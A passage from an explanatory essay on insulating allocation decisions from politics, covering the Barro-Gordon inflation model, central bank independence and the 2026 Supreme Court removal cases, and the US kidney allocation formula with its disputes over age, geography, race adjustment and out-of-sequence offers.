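Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned this reasoning into a model of inflation. A common version has two equations:

loss = π² + λ(y − yₙ − k)²

y = yₙ + b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected when they agreed on wages. Output is y, and its normal level is yₙ. The government would like output to be k percentage points above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage work or an election is near. The weight λ is how much the government cares about output compared with inflation, and b is how strongly unexpected inflation raises output. The government wants to minimize the loss.

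Let λ = 0.5, b = 1 and k = 4, and suppose that everyone expects zero inflation. If the government keeps its promise of zero inflation, output stays normal and the loss is 0.5 × 4² = 8. If it breaks the promise and allows inflation of 1.33%, output rises 1.33 points above normal and the loss falls to about 5.3.

To find the government's best choice for any level of expectations, substitute the second equation into the first and differentiate with respect to π. Expected inflation counts as fixed, because people have already signed their wage agreements. Setting the result to zero gives:

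π = λb[k − b(π − πᵉ)]

People who understand this will not go on expecting zero. If they expect 1.33%, the government's best choice is about 1.78%. If they expect 1.78%, it is about 1.93%. Expectations are correct only when π = πᵉ, and then the last term disappears:

π = λbk = 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2

Inflation is 2%. Since nobody is surprised, output is exactly at its normal level.

Now suppose the government can commit to an inflation rate before anyone agrees on wages. People will expect whatever rate it picks, so it cannot raise output by surprising them. Output is again normal, and the loss becomes π² + λk², which is smallest when inflation is zero.

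| Situation | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government binds itself and people believe it | 0% | 0 | 8 |
| People believe a promise that the government then breaks | 1.33% | 1.33 points | 5.3 |
| Government is free to choose and people know it | 2% | 0 | 12 |

The governments in the first and last rows have the same aims, but the one in the last row does worse by its own standards because it is free to choose. This makes the argument for insulation unusually strong, since it doesn't depend on politicians being corrupt, ignorant or out of step with voters.

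A government can sometimes get people to believe its promises without giving up control of monetary policy. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, examined a policymaker who deals with the same public year after year and wants people to believe its next promise. Inflation in their model is between the levels in the first and last rows of the table. It is closer to the last row when the policymaker cares little about the future, as is true of many governments shortly before an election.

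### A banker who dislikes inflation more than voters do

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed instead handing the decision to an independent and "conservative" central banker. *Estimating the Effect of Central Bank Independence on Inflation* (Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi, 2020) explains that "conservative" means only that the banker gives price stability more weight than the government does. If the banker's λ is 0.1 instead of 0.5, inflation in the example falls from 2% to 0.4%.

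The disadvantage of a conservative central banker is that output falls further after an economic shock. Suppose a jump in fuel prices would cut output by three points if inflation stayed as people expected. The government would accept one extra point of inflation to limit the fall in output to two points. The conservative banker would accept only about 0.3 points of extra inflation, and output would fall by 2.7. Rogoff concluded that the banker should dislike inflation more than the public does, but should still give some weight to output. Keeping inflation lower means more people lose their jobs in the recession, so the choice of banker already favours some people over others.

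Governments can also bind themselves in other ways, such as a fixed rule for money growth or a contract with the central bank. In allocating public resources, a points formula that nobody can alter resembles the fixed rule, and an independent committee resembles Rogoff's banker. The committee can respond to unforeseen cases, but the public has to trust its judgment.

### Do independent banks produce lower inflation?

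The best-known evidence is *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993), which scored the central banks of 16 rich countries for independence and compared the scores with economic results from 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, and about 8% in Spain and New Zealand, which had the least independent. Countries with independent banks did not have noticeably slower growth or higher unemployment. These results match the model, which predicts lower inflation with the same output.

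Many governments acted on the idea. Baumann and colleagues cite a count of 266 reforms to central banks' legal independence between 1985 and 2012, and 77% of them increased it.

But a comparison of 16 countries cannot establish that independence caused the low inflation. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that a powerful financial sector, which dislikes inflation, could cause both independence and low inflation. A country that has lived through very high inflation may also elect cautious governments and make its central bank independent to avoid a repeat. Baumann and colleagues list other reasons countries choose independence, such as federal systems with strong checks and balances, or pressure from international lenders. Some studies that accounted for more of these national differences found no link between independence and inflation, while others found one only in developed countries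 or in certain periods.

Legal independence can also differ from independence in practice. A statute may set a long term for the governor while governments keep replacing governors early, so some researchers measure how often the governor changes.

Baumann and colleagues tried to address the causal problem by estimating what average inflation would be after ten years if every country had an independent central bank, and what it would be if none did. They first mapped how politics, past inflation and other conditions might affect both independence and later inflation. They then modelled the path of inflation and the decision to grant independence separately, using a method that gives the right answer if either model is correct. They found no strong support for the claim that long-lasting independence necessarily lowers inflation. One of the three researchers, Rossi, worked at the Swiss National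 Bank, so the finding came partly from within central banking. There could still be a real effect that the data are too noisy to detect, and the result depends on their map of causes being right.

### Nixon's conversations with Arthur Burns

A country's laws rarely change, but a president can start pressing the central bank at any time. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, used this difference to study the US Federal Reserve. He searched presidents' daily schedules from 1933 to 2016 and found more than 800 personal contacts with Fed officials, lasting 53 minutes on average. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had six.

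A president may contact the Fed simply for advice in a recession, so most contacts are not evidence of political pressure. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode with a well-documented political motive. Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election, and he met the Fed's chairman, Arthur Burns, 17 times in each of the last two quarters of 1971. Drechsel built a statistical model of the economy in which contacts, interest rates, prices and output can all affect one another. He constrained the model so that political pressure was the main cause of the rise in contacts in late 1971, then used it to estimate the general effects of such pressure.

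He estimates that pressing the Fed half as hard as Nixon did, for six months, raises American prices by about 7% over the following decade, or roughly 0.7% a year. He finds little sign that output rose, and unemployment did not change, but ordinary interest rate cuts did raise economic activity.

Drechsel assumed that a pressure shock increases contacts, lowers interest rates and pushes prices up, so he could not have found prices falling at first. The size and persistence of the price increase and the absence of a boost to output are findings. Another difficulty is that Nixon also suspended the international exchange rate system in 1971. When Drechsel looked for a general inflation shock in that year without using the contacts data, he found only a short-lived rise in prices. His results were similar to the original ones when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. However,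 estimates of how much pressure there was outside the 1960s and 1970s are very uncertain.

Drechsel thinks publicity explains much of why political pressure on the Fed has different effects from an ordinary rate cut. Newspapers report that the president is pressuring the Fed, and people come to expect more inflation. That fits Barro and Gordon's model, in which only unexpected inflation raises output.

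Evidence from other countries is similar. Binder's 2021 study of 118 central banks, summarised in *Jawboning the Fed* (2026), found that pressure for lower rates was associated with higher inflation later. This correlation doesn't show that the pressure caused the inflation, because governments may press hardest when inflation is already difficult to control.

Together, the studies better support the claim that political pressure is harmful than the claim that a statute prevents it. The same legal protection against dismissal covered Fed governors under Nixon and Clinton, but Burns, a Republican and a friend of Nixon, reportedly gave in to pressure anyway.

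### Tucker's tests for handing over power

Even if insulation works, elected politicians may have no right to give away a particular decision. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, addressed this problem in *Unelected Power* (2018) by proposing conditions that a task should meet before a legislature gives it to an agency outside day-to-day politics.

Above all, the legislature must be able to state a clear goal, so that outsiders can tell whether the agency has met it. The public's preferences about that goal should be reasonably settled, and the agency should not have to make major choices about who gains and who loses, or about society's values. Tucker also asks whether politicians have trouble keeping their promises in the field, whether the agency's tools are likely to work, and whether independent experts can check its methods. The legislature must be able to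 supervise the agency, and the officials should care enough about their public reputation to stick to the goal.

Setting interest rates meets these tests fairly well. An inflation target is a single number, statisticians publish the inflation rate every month, and few voters want high inflation. The test about winners and losers is harder to meet.

Democratic critics have attacked central banks on this ground for two centuries. The majority opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States in 1832. Jackson objected that the bank served the wealthy and powerful while farmers, mechanics and labourers paid for it, and voters re-elected him by a wide margin.

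The modern version of the complaint concerns what central banks did after the 2008 financial crisis. They created money to buy government bonds, which pushed up the prices of bonds, shares and other assets. In 2012 the Bank of England reported that the richest 5% of households held 40% of British households' financial assets, excluding pensions. People with no assets gained nothing directly from the higher prices. In *Do Central Banks Serve the People?* (2018), the philosopher Peter Dietsch and two colleagues argued that central banks should no longer treat such effects as someone else's responsibility.

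Tucker accepts that monetary policy affects the distribution of wealth, but distinguishes this from choosing to redistribute it. A central bank that buys bonds to prevent a slump is not choosing to enrich bondholders, and Parliament can tax their gains if it objects. The policy may also have saved the jobs of people who own no assets, so its overall effect on inequality is unclear. This defence is reasonable where the legislature has a remedy, but it is of little use in organ allocation, because no tax or benefit can compensate a patient who dies waiting for a liver.

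### The tests applied to medicines, organs and homes

| Tucker's test | Medicines | Donor organs | Social housing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear goal | Partly met: QALYs measure health, but ministers also want investment and trade | Partly met: doctors can count survivors, but urgency and fairness compete with survival | Mostly unmet: need has no agreed unit |
| Settled public preferences | Unmet for special cases, such as end-of-life drugs | Met for saving lives, unmet for who should come first | Unmet: parties disagree about long waits and local ties |
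| Promises that politicians struggle to keep | Met: companies can profit if ministers give way | Partly met: nobody sells organs, but favours could damage donors' trust | Partly met: households make plans around their place on the list |
| Tools that work, and experts to check them | Mostly met for trials and cost estimates | Mostly met for medical predictions | Met for checking facts, not for ranking kinds of need |
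| No major choices about winners and losers | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet |
| Effective supervision by elected bodies | Possible if prices and estimates are public | Possible if results for different groups are public | Possible, since councils already approve schemes |

None of the three systems passes as a whole. An agency that controlled all medicine funding or all housing allocation would choose between groups of people every day, with no equivalent of the inflation target to judge it by.

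Narrower tasks fit Tucker's criteria much better. Estimating how many QALYs a drug adds is technical and has a checkable method, although the value judgments built into the QALY come from outside that method. Predicting whether a patient will survive a transplant and confirming that a housing applicant uses a wheelchair are similar tasks. But deciding how much wheelchair use should count against eight years of waiting fails Tucker's test about winners and losers, however expert the person deciding. A legislature that wants to follow Tucker can therefore insulate the assessments from political pressure and set the weights itself.

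A practical objection to dividing the work this way is that the assumptions behind an estimate, such as how long a drug's effect lasts, can change who gets treated as much as a change in the weights would. Elected bodies would have little real control through the weights unless they could see the important assumptions and knew what difference each one makes.

### Companies that expect ministers to give way

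Time inconsistency does apply to medicines. Under a firm limit of £30,000 per QALY, the drug in the earlier example can cost at most £24,000 more than current care. Suppose its maker believes that ministers, faced with angry patients, would accept £40,000 per QALY. It can then ask for £32,000 instead. If the company is right, the health service pays £8,000 more per patient for the same health gain, much as the government in the model gets 2% inflation and no extra output.

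A minister in this position may sincerely want a firm limit. But once the company has named its price, refusing means denying treatment to people who have appeared on television, while giving way means a loss spread over patients whom nobody can identify. The concessions on cancer drugs gave companies some reason to expect ministers to give way, and ministers' new power over the threshold gives them more. Insulating decisions on individual drugs would help, because a company that cannot win an exception has less to gain from holding out for one.

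The argument is harder to apply to organs and housing, where nobody raises a price in anticipation of a concession. But if exceptions go to those who apply the most pressure, applicants and their advisers will adapt by putting more effort into applying pressure, and each exception will encourage others to seek one.

The analogy does not hold when the dispute is about the rule itself. In the inflation model, one policymaker has one set of aims and fails to achieve them. But when the city council gave waiting time more weight, either its members had changed their minds about what fairness requires or voters had elected councillors with different views. Preventing the vote would have imposed an earlier council's aims instead of helping the current council achieve its own.

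The two cases also differ in who loses. In the model, binding the government reduces the loss from 12 to 8 and leaves output unchanged, so nobody in it has a sensible reason to object. Changing the weight on waiting time puts household B ahead of household A, and A may lose a home. No such change can benefit both households, because the number of homes stays the same.

A central bank's failures are also easier to measure than a housing agency's. If a bank aims for 2% inflation and produces 6%, everyone can see that it has missed. A housing agency might serve need badly for ten years and still publish respectable figures, because its own points system defines what counts as need.

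### Trump v. Cook

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about whether Congress can protect officials who run agencies from dismissal by the president. Neither case involved AI, but such protection is the main legal method of insulating an American agency, so the rulings limit what Congress could do for a new body that allocates public resources.

Lisa Cook is one of the Federal Reserve's seven governors. Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing finance agency accused Cook of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get better mortgage terms. President Trump announced that he was dismissing her, the first time in the Fed's 111 years that a president had tried to fire a governor. Cook sued, and a lower court let her stay in office while the case continued.

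The Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to lift that order. The majority, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, held that courts can review a president's claim to have cause for dismissing a governor. The cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. Before dismissal, the governor must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A social media post saying that Cook must resign did not meet these requirements.

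Roberts's reasoning resembles the economists'. He wrote that if any past misstep could serve as an excuse for dismissal, governors would know it and have it in mind when they voted. The majority also held that the Fed's protection is constitutional because the country's early national banks were also independent of the president.

The Court did not decide whether Cook had done anything wrong, whether the allegation would be sufficient cause if true, or exactly what "cause" means. Trump may try again with a proper procedure, and he has begun to. PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reported on 9 October that he had set up a committee to question her. Cook has declined to appear, and her lawyers call the process unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in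 White House hearing* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that the administration has set the hearing for 14 December. Even if Cook keeps her job, she will have spent more than a year fighting for it, and other governors will have noticed. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* describes the Fed's insulation after the ruling as only partial.

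### Trump v. Slaughter

The other case had the opposite outcome. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump alleged none of these and told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to create independent commissions. The FTC makes binding rules, judges whether companies have broken them and sues on behalf of the United States. The majority held that these are executive powers, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, and that the president must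 therefore be free to dismiss whoever exercises it.

Roberts, who also wrote this opinion, made a democratic argument as well as a historical one. He argued that when power is used badly, people should know whom to blame and "whom to fire". He added that agencies independent of the president tend to fall under the influence of Congress instead, so they are still not insulated from politics. This is a good objection to the idea that a fixed term creates a neutral expert. It is less persuasive about accountability, because a president answers for thousands of decisions at one election, and a voter angry about a single FTC ruling cannot vote on it separately.

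In dissent, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the general rule. Justice Barrett, who voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, also saw "serious tension" between the two results.

The majority did not define the limits of executive power or decide whether Congress can still protect the judges of specialised bodies, such as the Tax Court, from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the ruling may also raise doubts about protections for lower-ranking officials and ordinary civil servants.

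### Creating a new insulated agency in the United States

Suppose Congress created a board to ration a scarce drug in an epidemic and gave its members ten-year terms and protection from dismissal. If the board could issue binding rules, decide disputes and take hospitals to court, courts would probably strike down the protection under *Slaughter*. A board that only studied the evidence and recommended weights would be more likely to keep its protection, since the majority distinguished executive powers from investigative and informative ones. A board that handed out federal supplies without regulating anyone would fall between the two, and the Court has not settled such cases.

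Passing Tucker's tests would not be enough to protect the board in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that judges may look for a similar institution from the founding era, as they did with the early national banks. A new agency for organs or housing is unlikely to have one, even if its goal is clear. Congress could not safely give the task to the Fed either, because according to a footnote in *Cook*, the ruling does not extend to new regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

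Congress can still write an allocation rule into the statute itself, so that a president who wanted different weights would need a new law. It can require public notice before officials change a rule, or make the Senate approve the people in charge. It can also require a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts. Each requirement slows the board down, and delay in an epidemic could cause deaths. A president could also dismiss members whose votes the board needs, leaving it unable to act until the Senate confirmed replacements.

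The same approach would work for a computer program. Congress could fix the program's weights by law, require a public record of each change and let patients challenge the results in court. The president could probably still dismiss the head of the agency that runs it, but a new head would have to apply the same weights.

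## Kidneys in the United States: the allocation formula

Congress left the rule for allocating donor organs to a private network of transplant organisations, supervised by the federal health department, rather than creating an independent commission or writing the formula's weights into a statute. When a donor dies, the network's software uses a published formula to rank the patients who could receive each kidney. The formula relies on two statistical scores but is not modern AI, and anyone with the patients' records can recompute the order.

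About 100,000 Americans are waiting for an organ of some kind, and surgeons perform 40,000 transplants a year, according to the American Institutes for Research's *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System*. Over the past two decades, patients, hospitals, courts and officials have pressed for changes or exceptions to the formula. Some exposed mistakes, while others mainly wanted a larger share of the organs.

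### Who writes the rule

The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 provided for a national body, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), to match organs with patients. Its members include transplant hospitals and *organ procurement organisations*, the regional non-profits that recover organs from people who have died and offer them to hospitals. For almost 40 years a private non-profit, the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), ran the whole network under a federal contract.

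The health department sets the purposes of allocation in a regulation called the Final Rule. Policies must rest on sound medical judgment, make the best use of organs and avoid wasting them. A patient's place of residence may count only as far as those aims require. The OPTN chooses the weights within these limits, so it has instrument independence. As in housing, the difficulty is that the choice of weights determines who goes first.

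A committee of transplant professionals and patients drafts each policy change, the public comments on it, and the OPTN's board votes. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, can tell it to revise a policy or stop work on one. Anyone who believes a policy breaks the Final Rule can also write to the health secretary.

### How the formula ranks patients

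The software first scores the kidney on the *Kidney Donor Profile Index* (KDPI), which runs from 0% to 100%. A lower score means the kidney will probably last longer. The index originally combined ten facts about the donor, including age and diabetes, according to *New national allocation policy for deceased donor kidneys in the United States*, a study that simulated the present formula before it took effect.

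A second score, *Estimated Post-Transplant Survival* (EPTS), predicts how long the patient will live. It uses the patient's age, diabetes, years on dialysis (treatment that does some of the work of failed kidneys) and any earlier transplant. For a patient over 25 who is on dialysis and has neither diabetes nor an earlier transplant, the raw score is:

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1)

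A lower score means longer expected survival. A 30-year-old who has spent three years on dialysis scores 0.67, while a 60-year-old with the same history scores 2.08. Ten years on dialysis raise the score about as much as being 16 years older does.

The OPTN converts the raw scores to percentiles. Kidneys in the best 20% go first to a few groups with special priority, such as children and patients whose immune systems would reject almost any donor's kidney, and then to patients in the top 20% for expected survival.

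Points determine the order of patients within each group. Renal Fellow Network (2014), a blog for trainee kidney specialists, lists one point for each year of waiting, and additional points for immune sensitivity and for having donated an organ. The points for sensitivity rise steeply with its degree.

| | Years waited | Share of donors the patient would reject | Points for waiting | Points for sensitivity | Total |
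|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 9 | 0% | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Patient B | 5 | 92% | 5 | 6.71 | 11.71 |

B ranks ahead of A despite waiting four years less, because only about eight donors in 100 would suit B. A good tissue match can add as many as two points.

Erlanger (2019), a hospital system in Tennessee, tells patients that they can join the list before dialysis but gain no priority for waiting until they start dialysis or their kidney function falls below 20 millilitres a minute. A patient whose waiting time starts counting a year late has one point fewer at every offer after that.

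### Years of life and age discrimination

Before 2014, patients mostly received kidneys in the order they had joined the waiting list. A kidney likely to work for 30 years could go to someone with ten years to live, while a young patient could receive one that soon failed and then need another transplant.

In the 2000s the OPTN's kidney committee worked on a plan called *life years from transplant*. It would have given great weight to how much longer each patient would live with a new kidney than on dialysis, much as the British liver score now ranks patients by predicted benefit. If a transplant would add 15 years to a 35-year-old's life and four years to a 70-year-old's, the younger patient would usually have gone first, even after a much shorter wait. The committee dropped the plan after objections that it discriminated against older people.

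In February 2011 the committee next suggested giving most kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. Commenters objected that this also broke federal law on age discrimination. In September 2012 the committee proposed the present compromise, which uses age as one of four factors and applies the survival score only to the best fifth of kidneys. The OPTN estimated that its proposals would yield 8,380 extra years of life annually from the same supply of kidneys. The board approved them in June 2013, and they took effect in December 2014. In *OPTN/UNOS Approves New Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation Policy*, the patients' group Dialysis Patient Citizens welcomed much of the new formula but still had reservations about its use of age.

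Older patients clearly stood to gain from defeating the life-years plan, but they were relying on a law that Congress had passed for everyone, so their campaign differed from a request for a favour. The compromise also had a technical merit. The survival score predicts too poorly to rank individuals reliably, so the committee used it only to divide patients into two broad groups. If the formula had relied more heavily on such predictions, small errors could have decided who received a kidney.

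The committee has since kept this position. According to OPTN minutes (2025), members considered matching kidneys to patients by expected survival across the whole range but decided against it. They doubted the accuracy of both scores and worried that patients in the middle would lose out.

The 2014 formula also began counting waiting time from the start of dialysis, even for patients who joined the list years later. This helped people whose doctors had been slow to refer them, and it corrected a plain fault in the old rule, which had treated a late referral as if it were a shorter illness. After two years, UNOS announced that Black and Hispanic patients' share of transplants was no longer lower than their share of the waiting list. But UNOS was reporting on a system that it ran, and the comparison leaves out people who never reached the list.

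### Borders between donation areas

For decades, a kidney went first to patients listed in the territory of the local organ procurement organisation. The 58 territories had irregular borders, and similar patients on either side of a border could face very different waits. The Final Rule's limits on the use of geography made this system hard to defend.

The challenge began in 2017, when a patient in a Manhattan hospital sued because lungs from donors just across the river in New Jersey went first to New Jersey patients. The OPTN soon replaced the territories for lungs with a circle around the donor's hospital. Patients waiting for livers brought a similar case in 2018, and HRSA told the OPTN to remove the territories from its other policies.

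The OPTN (2019) proposed a circle around the donor with a radius of 250 nautical miles. Patients inside it gain points for being closer to the donor. Patients outside can also gain points for proximity, but these cannot lift them above anyone inside, because the circle is what the OPTN called a "hard boundary". Hospitals that expected to lose kidneys sued to stop the change but failed to get an injunction, and the policy took effect in March 2021.

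The dispute over livers was more bitter. Hospitals in the South and Midwest delayed the new rule in court until February 2020. In 2023 The Markup, a news site, and The Washington Post reported that liver transplants had fallen in several poorer states while New York and California gained. UNOS defended the rule, saying that more livers were reaching the sickest patients on the list and that transplants had risen nationally. Both accounts can be true, because a national improvement may still leave some states worse off. A comparison of listed patients also does not count people who die of liver disease without ever being listed.

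The patients who sued were right that the old borders had little medical justification. But their success also brought organs and revenue to large city hospitals, just as the old borders had protected hospitals elsewhere. A court could decide that those borders conflicted with the Final Rule without knowing how far a kidney should travel. Choosing 250 miles instead of 150 or 500 also meant deciding who would gain and who would lose.

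### A multiplier for Black patients

Until 2022 the formula also relied on an estimate of kidney function that was adjusted for Black patients. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the studies behind the equations, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other people with the same measured kidney function, so researchers multiplied Black patients' estimates by a fixed number, which was 1.159 in one widely used equation.

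Suppose that two patients have blood tests that give an unadjusted estimate of 18. A white patient is below the cut-off of 20 and starts to gain waiting time. For a Black patient the calculation continues:

18 × 1.159 = 20.9

The Black patient is now above the cut-off and gains nothing until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.3. Some laboratories used an older equation, whose multiplier was about 1.21 according to Midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2025), a summary of a case in Tennessee. With that multiplier, the estimate has to fall to 16.5. Since kidney disease can progress slowly, a patient could lose years of priority because of the difference.

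Doctors and medical students campaigned against the multiplier, arguing that race is a social category and a poor measure of biology. The OPTN prohibited race-adjusted estimates in July 2022. In January 2023 it required hospitals to identify the Black patients on their lists and restore the waiting time those patients had lost.

By June 2025 the correction had given more than 21,000 patients extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years, or 1.7 points, according to epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026), which summarises a study of over 181,000 adults. In the first year, 32% of Black patients' listings received a correction, according to research reported by CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado. Most of those patients were older, female and heavier than average.

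The study that epocrates summarises associated the policy with 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black patients. Hooper Lundy's *Corrections to Race-Based Kidney Function Estimates* (2026), a law firm's note on the same research, adds that access did not fall for other racial groups. Yet each kidney can go to only one person, so someone else must have missed an offer because of the extra priority. The loss was probably too small and too widely spread for the study to detect, or a growing supply of kidneys made up for it.

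The gains later levelled off, as one would expect when hospitals make the correction only once for each patient. A kidney specialist in ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates* pointed out that the policy helps only people who get on the waiting list, and that getting on it remains the harder problem.

Some patients are still suing. In February 2026 a federal judge in Georgia refused to dismiss a Black veteran's claim that UNOS had delayed his transplant by inflating his kidney function scores, according to Law360's *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*. He is suing under Title VI, which bars racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The ruling does not establish that UNOS broke the law. In the same month a judge in Los Angeles was considering whether a similar suit could cover thousands of patients nationwide, according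 to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

The OPTN has also removed the donor's race and hepatitis C status from the KDPI, its index of kidney quality. According to the American Kidney Fund, a patients' charity, each factor could previously raise a kidney's KDPI by up to 20%. The index had therefore made kidneys look less durable if the donor was Black.

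Among disputes over the formula, the one over the multiplier is the clearest case of outside pressure correcting an error. The published points table looked neutral, but the formula used a faulty laboratory figure without correction. Legally protecting the table from politicians would not have protected patients from this error, and a law freezing the whole system would have prevented its correction.

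### Families who asked for an exception

Campaigners against the multiplier wanted a different rule for everyone. Some families have instead asked a court to help one child.

Sarah Murnaghan, a ten-year-old in Philadelphia, needed new lungs in 2013. By 30 May she had spent 100 days in hospital, according to KETR's *Judge Gives Girl Who Needs New Lungs A 'Fighting Chance'* (2013). Few children's lungs become available, and the rules put children under 12 at the bottom of the list for adult lungs, however ill they were. Her parents took their case to the press and then to a federal judge, who ordered the health secretary to suspend the age rule for her. He issued a similar order for 11-year-old Javier Acosta the same week.

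In MPR News' *Judge's ruling challenges US transplant system* (2013), health law professor Lawrence Gostin argued that people who "complain more loudly or have political voice" should not get special treatment. An adult who would otherwise have received the lungs had no lawyer in the courtroom and probably never knew about the case.

Gostin's objection applies to the court order, but the family had found a weakness in the rule. Surgeons can sometimes trim adult lungs to fit a child, so an absolute age limit excluded some children who could have benefited. Lupkin (2013), in *Girl Prompts Organ Transplant Policy Review*, reported that the case had led the OPTN to re-examine the limit. The network then let doctors ask a panel of specialists to place a child under 12 on the adult list, a procedure other families could use without hiring a lawyer. Sarah received adult lungs that June and survived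 after a second transplant.

A Philadelphia judge did the opposite in May 2026. A seven-year-old girl with heart and kidney failure already had the most urgent status on the children's heart list, but her place also depended on how long she had waited in hospital. Her parents had cared for her at home, so that time began to count only in January 2026. They argued, according to Legal Newsline, that some children ahead of her could survive on a mechanical pump, which she could not use.

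Judge Chad Kenney refused to move her up. Legal Newsline (2026) quotes the Justice Department's warning that such cases would produce "never-ending litigation favoring those that retain counsel". Kenney agreed that the parents had not met the legal requirements for their claim. He also noted that the health secretary had not yet answered their letter about the policy and might still decide it needed revision.

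The parents' complaint about the categories had scientific support. Stanford Medicine describes research showing that the three urgency categories for children's hearts overlap in their risk of death, so a less sick child sometimes receives an offer before a sicker one. Ranking children within a category by waiting time can make this worse, because it rewards hospitals that list patients early. Kenney's decision protected children whose families had not sued, but left the rule unchanged. A petition to the health secretary is the better way to present such evidence, as long as the answer comes in time to help the child.

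### Kidneys that skip the list

Courts have rarely changed the order in which patients receive organs, but staff at organ procurement organisations have done so thousands of times. They are supposed to offer each kidney to patients in the order of the ranked list, but they sometimes bypass patients and offer it directly to a hospital that is likely to accept it. HRSA calls this "allocation out of sequence", which its *Staying Compliant* defines as allocation that departs from the ranked list and does not follow OPTN policy.

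Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025) reports that out-of-sequence kidney transplants rose from 342 in 2020 (2% of transplants from deceased donors) to 2,927 in 2023 (16%). Across all organs, procurement organisations skipped patients for 19% of transplants from deceased donors in 2024, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, which also cites The New York Times' finding that favouritism and convenience were partly to blame.

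Staff also have a better reason to go out of sequence, which is that a kidney deteriorates outside the body and each refusal takes time. *Contemporary prevalence and practice patterns of out-of-sequence kidney allocation*, which examined kidneys from 2022 and 2023, found that 33% of those allocated out of sequence had already been refused at least 100 times. Skipping ahead to a willing hospital may have been the only way to avoid wasting these kidneys.

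But some organisations placed no kidneys out of sequence while one placed 43% of them that way, and need alone does not easily explain the difference. The study that Hooper Lundy summarises found socioeconomic disparities in who benefited. The proportion of kidneys that went unused also rose between 2020 and 2023. That counts against the claim that skipping the list saves organs, though discards might have risen further without the practice.

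Hospitals' incentives contribute to the problem. The American Society of Nephrology, which represents kidney doctors, argues that regulators' high standards for survival after transplants can make hospitals too cautious about imperfect kidneys. To protect its statistics, a hospital may refuse a kidney that would have been better for the patient than dialysis.

HRSA ordered the OPTN to act in 2025, and the health department published a dashboard of out-of-sequence allocations. In a memo that July, HRSA (2025) rejected an argument against keeping to the list, saying the data did not support it. According to minutes the OPTN (2026) published in April, such allocations have fallen since 2025, but the network had consistently tracked only organs that reached a patient, so it was hard to audit what happened to the others. The network has now defined what counts as an offer and requires electronic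 records.

As with the housing questionnaire in St. Louis, the published rule controlled outcomes much less than it appeared to. No minister had interfered, but surgeons and procurement staff could still favour a familiar hospital. Federal pressure seems to have corrected this failure by making those choices visible. It is harder to create an authorised fast route for kidneys that most hospitals refuse. The kidney committee voted in mid-2025 to advance a proposal for one, but HRSA asked for revisions in July (OPTN, 2025), and a new working group took up the design.

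### Breaking up the UNOS contract

Congress and HRSA have changed who runs the network. UNOS had helped make policy, monitored hospitals' compliance and operated the software, so it was partly judging its own work. After hearings on safety failures and old technology, Congress passed the Securing the U.S. OPTN Act in 2023 to let the government split the work among several contractors.

Healthcare Purchasing News' *HRSA Announces Multi-Vendor Contract Awards for U.S. Organ Transplant System* reports that the OPTN's board became separate from UNOS's in 2024. An entirely new OPTN board, chosen in a national election, took office in July 2025. UNOS still maintains the matching software and manages the data under a contract that ends no later than 29 December 2026. UNOS (2026) lists the work it no longer does, including patient safety investigations and support for the policy committees.

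HRSA says the change increases accountability. In *Continuity of Patient Safety Activities for the OPTN* (2025), HRSA promised that patient safety work would not be interrupted during the transition. Separating the boards removed an obvious conflict of interest, and a contractor that performs badly is now easier to replace.

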